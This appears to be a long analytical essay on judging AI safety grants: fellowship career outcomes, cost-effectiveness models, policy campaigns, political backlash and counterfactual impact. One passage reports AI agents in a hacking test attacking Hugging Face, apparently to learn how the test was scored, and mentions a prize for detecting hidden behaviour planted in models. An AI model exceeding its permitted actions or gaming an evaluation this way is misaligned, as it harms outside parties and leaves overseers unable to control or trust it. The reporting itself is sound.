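| MATS survey, 2024 | 72 | 78% | 1.4% | 46% | none |
| MATS survey, 2025 | 123 | 50% to 95%, depending on the count | no reliable figure | not given | none |
| Clay's profiles | 647 | about 80% | about 4.5% | not a survey | none |

Shorter programmes may keep fewer people in AI safety. The founder of ML4Good writes in *Best practices already exist* that about 150 of the programme's roughly 400 alumni now work in the field, but tells readers to discount the figure because the programme is his own.

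Taken at face value, Clay's figures suggest that a fellowship is unlikely to do net harm through the people who leave safety work. With 80% in safety and 4.5% in other jobs at AI companies, the harm would outweigh the good only if each person in the second group did more than about 18 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. In 2023, MATS instead judged one more safety researcher to be worth 5 to 10 additional capabilities researchers, partly because most capabilities researchers did "pointless stuff like image generation".

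That judgment was about the median capabilities researcher, though, and someone on Anthropic's pretraining team is not the median. The 18-to-1 margin also shrinks once the funder subtracts people who would have entered safety anyway. If 60 of every 80 would have entered anyway, the programme gets credit for only 20, and the margin falls to about 4 to 1. The funder may also need to discount the harm, because MATS believed that most of its scholars would have worked in AI or machine learning without the programme.

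The surveys' main omission is how large these discounts should be. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a critical review, objects that this figure combines two very different answers and that the survey has no comparison group. It also highlights the finding that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People this motivated were more likely than most to find another way into the field.

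Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, thinks instead that without it, junior researchers would move to a research hub on small grants and hope that a mentor answered their emails, while safety organisations would still struggle to hire. He agrees that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

MATS already has most of what it would need to estimate how its fellowship affects people's careers. In its 2026 selection, each mentor's stream ranked its applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. Applicants just below the cut-off should resemble those just above it, so comparing the two groups' jobs three years later would give a fair estimate of that effect. Some of those who missed out would join another fellowship, which a funder choosing between programmes also needs to know.

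In 2023 Bergal's team asked 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. Without prompting, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding. Bergal notes that the team found some respondents through field-building organisations, and that a survey run by the funder may have made people think of its grantees. The sample also misses anyone whom the same programmes put off or sent into product work, so it can show that programmes influence careers but provides little evidence about harm.

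A programme has most control over those later choices when it selects applicants. MATS told critics in 2023 that it kept its pay well below that of industry internships and required applicants to engage seriously with safety questions, to deter people who mainly wanted a job in AI. In 2026 it ranked applicants to its empirical track by research skills (50%), technical execution (35%) and soft skills (15%). It asked about motivation at an earlier stage, but motivation had no separate weight in that score. A funder worried about where fellows end up should ask how much motivation counts in the final choice.

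### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that Dan Hendrycks directs, tried to quantify the benefits of field-building. Its unit was the quality-adjusted research year, a year of safety research weighted by its quality.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* covers a ten-day programme for high-school students, an undergraduate course, a student group at a top university and undergraduate research stipends. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize for detecting hidden behaviour planted in AI models, along with a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. In tentative results, the professional programmes compared well with paying a scientist for one year or a PhD student for five. The Center meant its cost-effectiveness models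 to support decisions rather than settle them.

One of the most influential assumptions is that a research scientist is worth about ten PhD students. Suppose a workshop leads one scientist and five PhD students to spend an extra year each on safety, and the same money would fund eight years of PhD research. The workshop produces 15 PhD-equivalent years with the tenfold weight, but only 6 with equal weights, which is fewer than the 8 the money could have funded. The defence of the weight, in the comments on *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, is that few people become scientists and that scientists' work gets far more citations. A reader who checked the published code found every ability setting equal to one and asked where the tenfold difference came from.

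The other assumption matters more for judging whether a grant does net good or harm. The models count only benefits to technical safety research, so a participant who goes on to speed up AI at a company counts as zero, and the worst result the models can give is that the money was wasted. A funder could use the models to compare programmes it already believes are beneficial. To decide whether a programme is beneficial at all, it would first have to add a negative value for some careers.

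### Safety staff at AI companies

The remaining group, alumni who join frontier AI companies, determined whether the net effect in the worked example was positive or negative. Alumni surveys usually count a job on a frontier company's safety team as a success, and many of the people who teach fellows hold such jobs. MATS's mentors include staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

The case for these jobs is that the companies build the dangerous systems, so their staff can test a model before release and apply safeguards that outsiders can only recommend. MATS argued in 2023 that it was important to place competent safety researchers in new organisations early. One of its alumni was about to join an Anthropic team that deliberately trains models to misbehave in order to study them, and hoped the work would inform the company's policies on building more powerful systems.

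The argument against placing safety researchers at AI companies is that the company gets a skilled employee and a better reputation, and may use both to move faster. The dispute over human feedback began with safety researchers at OpenAI whose technique went into ChatGPT. Safety work is also hard to separate from capabilities work. One person in the MATS survey described their job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". A commenter on Bergal's essay, who expects most current alignment research to be useless, hoped that recent recruitment would bring AI companies few new employees.

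Bergal takes a milder position. She thinks many of the people now joining established safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by starting or joining field-building organisations. If so, a company safety job would be a poor use of a talented person, but not harmful.

The effect depends largely on whom the company would have hired instead. If it would have found a researcher who was equally able and equally concerned about risk, the fellowship has changed little inside the company. If it would have hired somebody less concerned, the alum probably helps. If the post would have stayed empty, the company gains both the extra safety work and any extra speed. The reputational harm probably comes mostly from a company's first and best-known safety hires, since one more researcher on a large team will reassure few people.

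To judge whether safety jobs at AI companies reduce catastrophic risk, a funder would need to weigh evidence that safety teams have delayed releases or changed how companies train their models against evidence that their research ended up in products. Surveys of job titles don't provide this. Until a funder has such evidence, it should calculate a programme's value twice, first counting company safety jobs as good and then counting them as bad. A programme that sends most of its alumni to government and independent groups will have a positive value in both calculations.

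### Founding organisations

Some alumni start organisations, which then make their own choices about whom to hire and what to sell. MATS says that around 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs one of these startups, Apollo Research, says it would not exist without MATS. Much of a training programme's value may therefore come from a few founders, and an average over all alumni would hide this.

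In September 2026, Coefficient Giving was looking for founders directly through *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. Grants to founders can also draw people out of AI companies. 80,000 Hours describes seed funding for two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and had other offers. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

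The founding of Mechanize shows how an organisation's staff can use its expertise in ways its funders did not intend. Open Philanthropy funded Epoch AI to study where AI was heading, so that governments and the public would have better information. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, left with two colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, to start Mechanize. The company builds tasks for training AI systems and aims to automate all work.

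Funders could have seen the general risk, though none could have predicted that particular company. Epoch's staff learned what drives AI progress and how to write hard tasks that a computer can score, as they did for FrontierMath, and AI companies will pay for both. People can also enjoy forecasting AI without wanting to slow it down. Before the first grant, a funder could have asked Epoch's leaders whether they thought faster automation would be good, and what they would do if they left. Honest answers would have helped the funder roughly estimate how likely the expertise was to speed up AI.

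The founding of Mechanize doesn't show that funding Epoch was a mistake. Mechanize's founders were capable people who might have started a similar company anyway, and other firms sell training tasks, so the grants to Epoch are responsible only for whatever they added to that work. The benefit on the other side is everything Epoch has published for people outside the AI companies. Coefficient Giving has kept funding Epoch, so it evidently still thinks the balance is good.

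METR, a non-profit, measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research studies how to control AI systems even if they are working against their operators. In July 2026, agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI brought in both organisations to investigate, and they published their reports on 26 August. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

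Without outside investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of what its agents had done and why. Few people have the skills to check such an account, and many of them work for OpenAI or its competitors. METR and Redwood could check it because philanthropists had been funding them for years. Stan traces Redwood's part in the investigation to a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. The reports came out less than seven weeks after the attack, so a funder who had started building a team in July would have been too late.

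A funder couldn't have foreseen this attack either, but it could have foreseen that some AI company would eventually have a serious accident and that the company's own account would need checking. That was a good reason to pay for independent experts before anyone knew what they would investigate. The staff of METR and Redwood could have gone to work for AI companies too, and it was partly luck that they were still there in July 2026.

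Their independence also has limits. OpenAI chose to invite them, and a company with more to hide might refuse to admit investigators or restrict what they see. A favourable report could also reassure the public more than it should, so a funder might make the freedom to publish criticism a condition of the grant. Because so much safety funding depends on AI valuations, a crash could end the investigators' funding just as companies were cutting their own safety budgets.

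## Policy work and public advocacy

METR and Redwood were able to examine the July 2026 attack because OpenAI let them. A law could require every AI company to give investigators access after a serious accident, and a funder might pay a policy group to campaign for such a law. But the law may not pass, and even if it does, it may not lower catastrophic risk.

Passing the law is an intermediate goal, a result that matters only because of what it leads to. The grant's expected effect is the chance of achieving that goal multiplied by the expected effect of achieving it. Suppose a campaign gives a 10% chance to a law that would otherwise have none, and the funder somehow knows that figure exactly. If the law works as intended it lowers risk by 200 units, and if it backfires it raises risk by 200. If *s* is the probability that it works as intended, the grant lowers risk by

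0.1 × (200*s* − 200(1 − *s*)) = 40*s* − 20 units.

The grant lowers risk by 8 units if *s* is 70% but raises it by 4 if *s* is 40%. A funder who can't tell which value is right can't tell whether the grant would help or harm, even if they know the 10%. Hiring better campaigners doesn't solve this, because if the law is more likely to backfire than to work, doubling its chance of passing also doubles the expected harm.

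A failed campaign can also do harm, for instance by leaving opponents better organised. The last column below assumes that failure, which happens nine times in ten, raises risk by 5 units.

| Chance that the law works as intended | Expected risk reduction if failure is harmless | Expected risk reduction if failure costs 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −4 | −8.5 |
| 50% | 0 | −4.5 |
| 60% | 4 | −0.5 |
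| 70% | 8 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 16 | 11.5 |

Even this small downside means the funder has to be about 61% confident in the law, instead of 50%, for the campaign to be worth anything.

### Tighter regulation

The best argument for regulation is that it puts the same burden on every company. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a law can remove that disadvantage. The best argument against it is Muehlhauser's worry in 2020 that the lead in AI might pass to countries with lower safety standards.

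Muehlhauser asked about regulation in general, but funders can now look at specific bills, such as the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). These developers would have to report incidents, submit to independent audits and keep assessing their models' safety. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

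These provisions could backfire in very different ways. Reporting an accident takes little time, so that duty seems unlikely to give another country the lead. The power to suspend a model might prevent a catastrophe, but a government could also use it erratically or to punish a company it disliked. The computing threshold could go out of date. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, judged in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations would already be unworkable.

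A funder will therefore learn more by assessing each provision separately than by asking whether regulation is good. Berger and Oehlsen described a similar test in 2025, writing that Open Philanthropy was usually sceptical of rules that would do little about the worst risks. The July attack has since strengthened the case for compulsory reporting and audits, because OpenAI's own controls failed to contain its agents.

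### Export controls on AI chips

Export controls partly address Muehlhauser's worry about less careful countries. If American companies can't sell their most advanced chips to China, Chinese developers have less computing power, and American developers can spend longer on safety without losing their lead. Berger and Oehlsen think it's very important for democracies to keep their advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. Chips are also easier to count and track than software. Open Philanthropy has funded think tanks to study ways to enforce rules through the chips themselves, according to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025).

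However, a longer lead reduces risk only if the leading companies use it to work on safety, and they might use it to build faster. Controls could also push China into making its own chips, which would end American influence over its supply, and could make the two governments less willing to agree on limits. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62* reported that in 2025 China turned away from Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, after comments by the American commerce secretary. This suggests that China will sometimes give up computing power to avoid depending on the United States.

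The US has since moved to both loosen and tighten its controls on chip exports. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has halted H200 shipments to China. In November the department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres, and members of both parties tried to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill.

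A funder who helped win the original controls could have counted them as a success before the government licensed the sales. An estimate of the value of a campaign for export controls therefore needs a third number, the chance that the government keeps and enforces them. If that chance is 50%, a campaign with a 10% chance of winning the controls has a 5% chance of producing controls that last.

### A pause or slowdown

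Muehlhauser's uncertainty about speeding AI up also applies to slowing it down. A pause would leave more time for safeguards but postpone economic growth. If only some developers paused, the others would catch up. If chips and ideas kept accumulating during a pause, progress could be more abrupt afterward, as Christiano feared in the dispute over human feedback.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* cites the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as precedents showing that a government can slow an industry through regulation. But other countries went on growing the crops and building the reactors, and they could likewise continue developing AI if only the United States paused.

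A pause is a much more realistic goal than it was in 2020. In July 2026 about 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies called on the government to slow the automation of AI research. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Around the same time, a national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. These developments make a pause more likely, but they are little evidence that a pause would lower risk.

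Whether a pause would lower catastrophic risk depends on its terms. The Sanders and Casar bill would end the pause once the new agency was in place, even if researchers had made no progress on safety. The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to break into secured systems without authorisation, which OpenAI's agents showed in July, so its ban on releasing superintelligence might cover systems that already exist. A pause that several countries observed, with a safety test for ending it, would be more likely to lower risk but much less likely to happen.

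### The evidence on backlash

Political attacks on safety funders began in earnest in October 2023. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would distract from AI's present harms and help AI companies with ties to the funder. A week later, *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) described several new institutes, most of them linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

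In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, blamed Open Philanthropy's "propaganda money" for American distrust of AI (Fortune, 2025). He cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The polling is poor evidence for his claim, because the two countries differ in many ways besides Open Philanthropy's grants.

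Critics have also used a funder's unrelated grants against it. In February 2026 Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* attacked Coefficient Giving over criminal-justice grants that it had stopped making in 2021. In October The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* described METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack as part of a plot to slow AI. Much of its evidence was shared funders, past employers and accounts on an online forum, which don't establish a plot. But the article shows how a funder's advocacy grants can damage the credibility of independent experts the funder also supports. Leicht had warned funders about this kind of guilt by association a year earlier.

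Some of the material that discredits safety advocates may come from their opponents. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes reporting that linked Build American AI, the sister organisation of the industry-funded super PAC Leading the Future, to an account called "John Doomer". The account posted violent messages in the style of an anti-AI extremist.

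It is harder to tell whether any of this has stopped a safety bill from becoming law. The usual example is California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of the largest models. According to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, some venture capital firms spread a rumour that the bill would send startup founders to jail, the Brookings Institution called this a misrepresentation, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, California enacted SB 53, a narrower safety law by the same legislator, Scott Wiener, whom voters elected to Congress in November 2026. The failed campaign may have helped SB 53 pass, so a funder shouldn't assume that every failure leaves things worse.

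The industry then sought federal preemption, a national rule that overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI law after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The replacement was a defeat for regulation, but it probably had little effect on catastrophic risk because the original law was mainly about discrimination by automated systems.

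Leicht thinks the safety side could do itself more damage. In *The Flood* (July 2026) he expected AI company employees to give very large sums to a handful of Washington advocacy groups with much the same strategy. He argued that money flowing through so few groups would provoke opponents and make politicians suspicious, and could "burn the entire issue area".

Leicht's main example is the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. It offered a federal version of the strictest state laws on advanced AI in return for preempting many state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the preemption would last three years. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading safety group, responded with advertisements against Trahan. Leicht reports that the advertisements left out the draft's safety provisions and linked preemption to murders and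 school shootings. He fears that other politicians will expect the same treatment if they propose a compromise on safety.

Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it probably wouldn't have passed anyway. He also thinks the groups' strategy was reasonable. They expected better terms if they waited, and their allies, including child-safety groups and labour unions, would never have accepted preemption in exchange for rules on catastrophic risk.

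The terms improved in November 2026, when Trahan proposed letting states keep any law stricter than the federal one. The Democrats' election victory that month probably contributed more to this than the advertisements did. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the change. The new version may be better for safety but less likely to pass, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and the Democrats will have 56.

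### Would the opposition have organised anyway?

Backlash counts against a grant only if the grant caused it or made it worse. The best evidence that AI companies and investors would have organised anyway comes from cryptocurrency. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* reports that the crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, raised $260 million in 2024. The industry faced no equivalent of the AI safety movement. The investor Marc Andreessen backed both Fairshake and the newer AI super PAC Leading the Future. Eth says in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that Leading the Future set out to copy Fairshake's methods.

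The comparison makes it likely that something like Leading the Future would exist even without safety grants. It is weaker evidence about how soon the committee would have formed, how much it would have raised or whom it would have attacked. The committee chose the New York legislator Alex Bores as its first major target because he had written his state's AI safety law, so at least some of its spending was a response to a policy success.

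Industry money also provoked a backlash. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Bores in a June 2026 congressional primary, while Public First, a rival group that favours regulation, spent $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the fight mobilised safety advocates, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. After OpenAI employees protested, Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future.

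The November results weren't a clear victory for either group. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. The success rates aren't comparable, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats. Its spending also didn't reliably get candidates to agree with its donors. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the donors opposed.

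Eth had predicted that heavy spending by both sides would make voters pay more attention to AI, which would help the side that most voters already agreed with. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good. That fits his prediction, but a year of AI-enabled hacking and disputes over data centres could explain it too. Even if Eth is right, opponents can portray the rules Public First supports as written for Anthropic's benefit. By September, half of the $80 million raised by Public First's political arm had come from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

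On this evidence, backlash has made safety policy harder in some places but hasn't stopped it from gaining support. When estimating a grant's net effect, a funder might subtract a little for possible backlash to ordinary policy research, and more for attack advertisements or campaigns that hide who is paying for them.

### Choosing what to fund

Funders who are unsure which goals are good can pay for research into the question. In the example at the start of this section, a funder who thinks the law is equally likely to help or harm expects no net gain from the campaign if failure is harmless. If a study could first determine with certainty whether the law would help, the funder would pay for the campaign only if it would, and the expected gain would rise from 0 to 10 units. If the study were right only three times in four, the expected gain would be 5 units. But research takes time, and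 Congress may write the law before the study is finished.

A funder can also pay for expertise that would be useful for many goals. In his 2020 essay for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser described two foundations that paid for a study of the Soviet nuclear arsenal as the country was breaking up. The researchers presented their findings to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and helped draft a law to secure the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Muehlhauser chose the case to show how much good technology policy can do, so it doesn't show what such grants usually achieve.

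AI experts were in similar demand in the summer of 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book warning that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, had arranged to meet one member of Congress in September, but about six came to ask him basic questions. A funder who has already paid for good advisers can benefit from such a moment without having guessed which bill Congress would consider. But the advisers may use their influence for a goal that turns out to be harmful, and they are easy to attack, as the Politico article showed.

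Supporting groups across the political spectrum makes it less likely that the issue will become associated with one party. This is harder than just giving more money, because the source of a policy group's funding affects what it can achieve. Coefficient Giving explains that conservative groups benefit from having recognisably conservative donors, and that some of these groups may not suit Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. Many grantees also don't want a single donor to supply most of their budget, so a dollar from someone else can allow Good Ventures to give another.

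Humans First is an example of how funding advocacy can go wrong. The Center for AI Safety incubated this conservative campaign group and lent it money, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The group gave up its plan to unite the left and the right, and the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traced its origins to Open Philanthropy's money. A conservative group that looks like a liberal donor's creation may do more harm than no group at all, because it gives conservatives a reason to distrust the next one.

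The remaining choice is to commit to one goal, which may be the only way to pass a major law. Blocking a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one, so a campaign for new rules needs allies who will stay with it for years. Leicht's 2025 essay warns against creating a mass movement for this purpose. People join movements for simple, lasting demands, while the policies that would reduce AI risk keep changing. Members may also care more about other harms from AI and gradually take over the movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a supporter of broad campaigns agrees that advocates may have to give up some control, but thinks this is worthwhile to reach people already angry about AI.

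In the 2026 elections, public concern about AI helped elect lawmakers who want safety rules, but it also led voters in 43 cities to restrict data centres, which may do little about catastrophic risk. A funder that commits to one goal should therefore choose one that would still be useful if its views about AI turned out to be wrong. Compulsory incident reporting meets that test much better than a pause, because it would help governments notice if a policy was failing.

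## What would have happened without the grant

A grant's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. A law might pass without a particular campaign, and a research group might open without a particular funder. If a project lowers catastrophic risk by 100 units but would have gone ahead unchanged with somebody else's money, the grant caused none of that reduction and only freed the other money for something else.

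When a funder turns a project down, the project may end, start later, run on a smaller scale or find another funder, and its staff may move to other work. The invented figures below show how each possibility affects the value of a grant to a project worth 100 units.

| If the funder says no | Chance | Value of the project | Other effects of saying no | Gain from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project ends and its staff leave the field | 10% | 0 | 0 | 100 |
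| The project ends and its staff do other safety work | 20% | 0 | +40 | 60 |
| The project starts a year late | 20% | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| The project runs at a smaller size | 10% | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Another funder pays and gives up its own next choice | 40% | 100 | −60 | 60 |
| Expected value | | 56 | −16 | 60 |

Without the grant, the project would be worth 56 units on average. The additional share, the fraction of the project's effect that would not have occurred without this funder's money, is 44%, or 44 units. Two adjustments bring the grant's value to 60 units. Without the grant, the staff might have done useful work elsewhere, which subtracts 8 units, and the other funder might have had to give up its next choice, which adds 24. A project's harm needs its own additional share, which may differ from the share for its benefit.

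### Finding out what would happen

Applicants know best what they would do without the money, but they have a reason to say that the project would not go ahead. A funder can ask for facts that are harder to exaggerate. An organisation's accounts show how many months it can keep going. If it submits two budgets, one for the full grant and one for half, the funder can see what it would cut. If it lists its other funding applications, the funder can call the people deciding on them.

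Those calls should cover both the likely decision and when it will come. 80,000 Hours warns that even if another funder eventually says yes, the founder may have taken a job by then, or the opportunity may have passed. If another funder has refused, the project is less likely to get money elsewhere, but the refusal may also mean that the funder found a fault in the project.

Job offers help a funder estimate whether staff would leave without a grant and what work the world would lose elsewhere if they stayed. The two researchers Coefficient Giving funded as they left a major AI company had other offers. If those offers came from strong safety teams, the value of the work the researchers would have done there counts against the grant. If the offers were for work on making models more capable, the grant also prevented some harm.

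Funders can also look at what other funders plan to support. Jaan Tallinn gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside advisers to recommend grants. One adviser, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), explains in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he gave training programmes low priority that year, partly because he expected others to fund them. He was right that others would fund them, since Bergal's team at Coefficient Giving was already spending heavily on them.

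He also published estimates of how much more money each organisation on his list could use. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, needed none for the time being, while others could each have used more than $2 million. Such estimates go out of date quickly, and he tells donors to check with an organisation before giving it a large sum. He expects donors to make the most difference when they know of good people or projects that large funders haven't found.

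An organisation's actions before a grant can be better evidence than its prediction of what it would do without one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had considered running a fellowship but hadn't started one. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, suggested the idea again and offered a grant, and the institute went ahead. According to 80,000 Hours, his advice and the money made the difference. The institute might still have launched the fellowship a year or two later, so the grant may only have made it start sooner.

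### When another funder would have paid

Displacement happens when a grant frees another funder's money, which then goes to that funder's next choice. Suppose that a project is worth 100 units and there is a 70% chance that another funder would have paid for it. If that funder's next choice is worth 60 units, the expected totals are:

- With the grant: 100 + (0.7 × 60) = 142 units
- Without the grant: 0.7 × 100 = 70 units

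The grant is worth the difference, 72 units. More generally, if the project is worth *B*, the chance that another funder would have paid is *p*, and the freed money produces *D*, then the grant is worth

(1 − *p*) × *B* + *p* × *D*.

| What happens to the freed money | *D* | Value of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for other good work | 60 | 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72 |
| It sits unspent | 0 | 0.3 × 100 = 30 |
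| It pays for work that raises risk | −20 | 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 16 |

Of the 72 units, 42 come from the other funder's next choice and 30 from the project that the grant pays for. A funder who expects displacement therefore needs to know about the other funder's priorities as well as the project. A grant to a good project can also be harmful overall if the other funder spends the freed money on work that raises risk, though in this example that work would have to raise risk by more than about 43 units.

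A grant can also draw other funders' money towards a project, which grantmakers call leverage. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of a charity that spends $1 million on mosquito nets, which leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that it would have spent on something else. The charity can claim credit for the extra nets, but has to subtract whatever the $400,000 would otherwise have achieved. If the foundation would have spent it on something better than nets, the leverage did harm. An AI safety funder who offers to match other people's donations should make the same subtraction.

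### Open Philanthropy's review of a 2015 grant

Open Philanthropy tried to work out what one of its early AI grants had changed. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked researchers for proposals to make AI robust and beneficial. It planned to give out about $6 million in the first wave of a $10 million programme financed by Elon Musk (Good Ventures, *Future of Life Institute*). Open Philanthropy contributed another $1,186,000 so that FLI could fund more high-quality proposals (Open Philanthropy, *Future of Life Institute general support*).

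FLI funded 37 projects. A year and a half after they began, Open Philanthropy's staff assessed which of them had depended on its contribution (Open Philanthropy, *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*, 2017).

Open Philanthropy's staff started with the proposals that FLI didn't yet have enough money to support when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. About eight of the 37 were "below the bar". Going by their first-year reports, six of the eight had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Eight is a plausible number, since many of the projects ran for three years at an average of around $60,000 a year, and $1,186,000 would pay for six or seven of those. But the staff weren't sure that all eight depended on the grant, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by giving other projects less.

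Open Philanthropy also took most of the credit for getting four projects funded. Its scientific adviser, Dario Amodei, sat on FLI's review panel and argued for sending 11 proposals to the second round. Ten went through, and four of those received grants. The staff believed, but weren't certain, that none of the ten would have reached the second round without him.

The four projects may overlap with the eight, so the total could be from 8 to 12. Amodei's support also added no money. If his four projects received grants that would otherwise have gone to four others, Open Philanthropy deserves credit only for how much better his four were than those others.

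Some projects might also have gone ahead without FLI. Eight of the 37 grants went to people or organisations in the effective altruism community who were fairly likely to do similar work anyway. The staff thought the same of at least some of the six policy and strategy projects. They had grown more worried about researchers who describe their existing work as safety research to win a grant. If a researcher would have done the same work on an ordinary university grant, the additional share is close to zero, even if no other safety funder would have paid.

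Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, thought four of the 37 projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. The published review doesn't say how many of these 13 were among the eight that had been below the bar. If FLI's panel was good at ranking proposals, the best projects would have received money anyway, and the contribution paid mostly for weaker ones. A funder who divided the success of the whole competition by the money spent would then overestimate what the extra $1,186,000 achieved.

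The competition as a whole led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, by FLI's count, and its grantees organised or took part in 87 workshops. It may also have made AI safety a more respectable subject for researchers. But FLI would have held the competition anyway, so Open Philanthropy judged that its money had a "probably relatively small" effect on these wider benefits. It didn't discuss whether the contribution had let FLI save some of Musk's money for later.

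Howie Lempel, who had handled the contribution for Open Philanthropy, believed the benefits were worth the money but was less confident they were worth the substantial time he had spent. Dewey had helped FLI run the competition before joining Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff read the review before publication. Lempel and Dewey therefore had reasons to be generous about a process they had worked on, which makes their modest conclusion more believable.

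### When staff time is the limit

Lempel's doubt about his time would be more serious today. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers regularly report that a shortage of staff limits how much they give, and 80,000 Hours has heard the same from other major funders. Muehlhauser told prospective recruits that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If it hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, that money usually stays in an account for another year. He was recruiting, so he had a reason to emphasise the shortage.

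A grantmaker that gives away $30 million a year gives as much as the whole FLI contribution about every two weeks. It should compare grants by how much good they do per week of staff time. Suppose a new project is worth 72 units after allowing for displacement and takes four weeks to investigate, while renewing an existing grant is worth 30 units and takes one week. The new project is worth 18 units per week of staff time and the renewal is worth 30, so the renewal should come first if there is enough money for both.

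Another funder is also less likely to have funded the project if it is short of staff, because it may not have had time to investigate it. If the chance that another funder would have stepped in falls from 70% to 30% in the earlier example, and any money the grant frees up goes unspent, the grant is worth 70 units instead of 30.

Money that a grant saves another funder may still do some good later. If there is a 70% chance that the other funder would have paid for a project worth 100 units, and it spends the freed money a year later on work worth 40 units, the grant is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58 units. But if the other funder is still short of grantmakers next year, the freed money may only add to its unspent funds.

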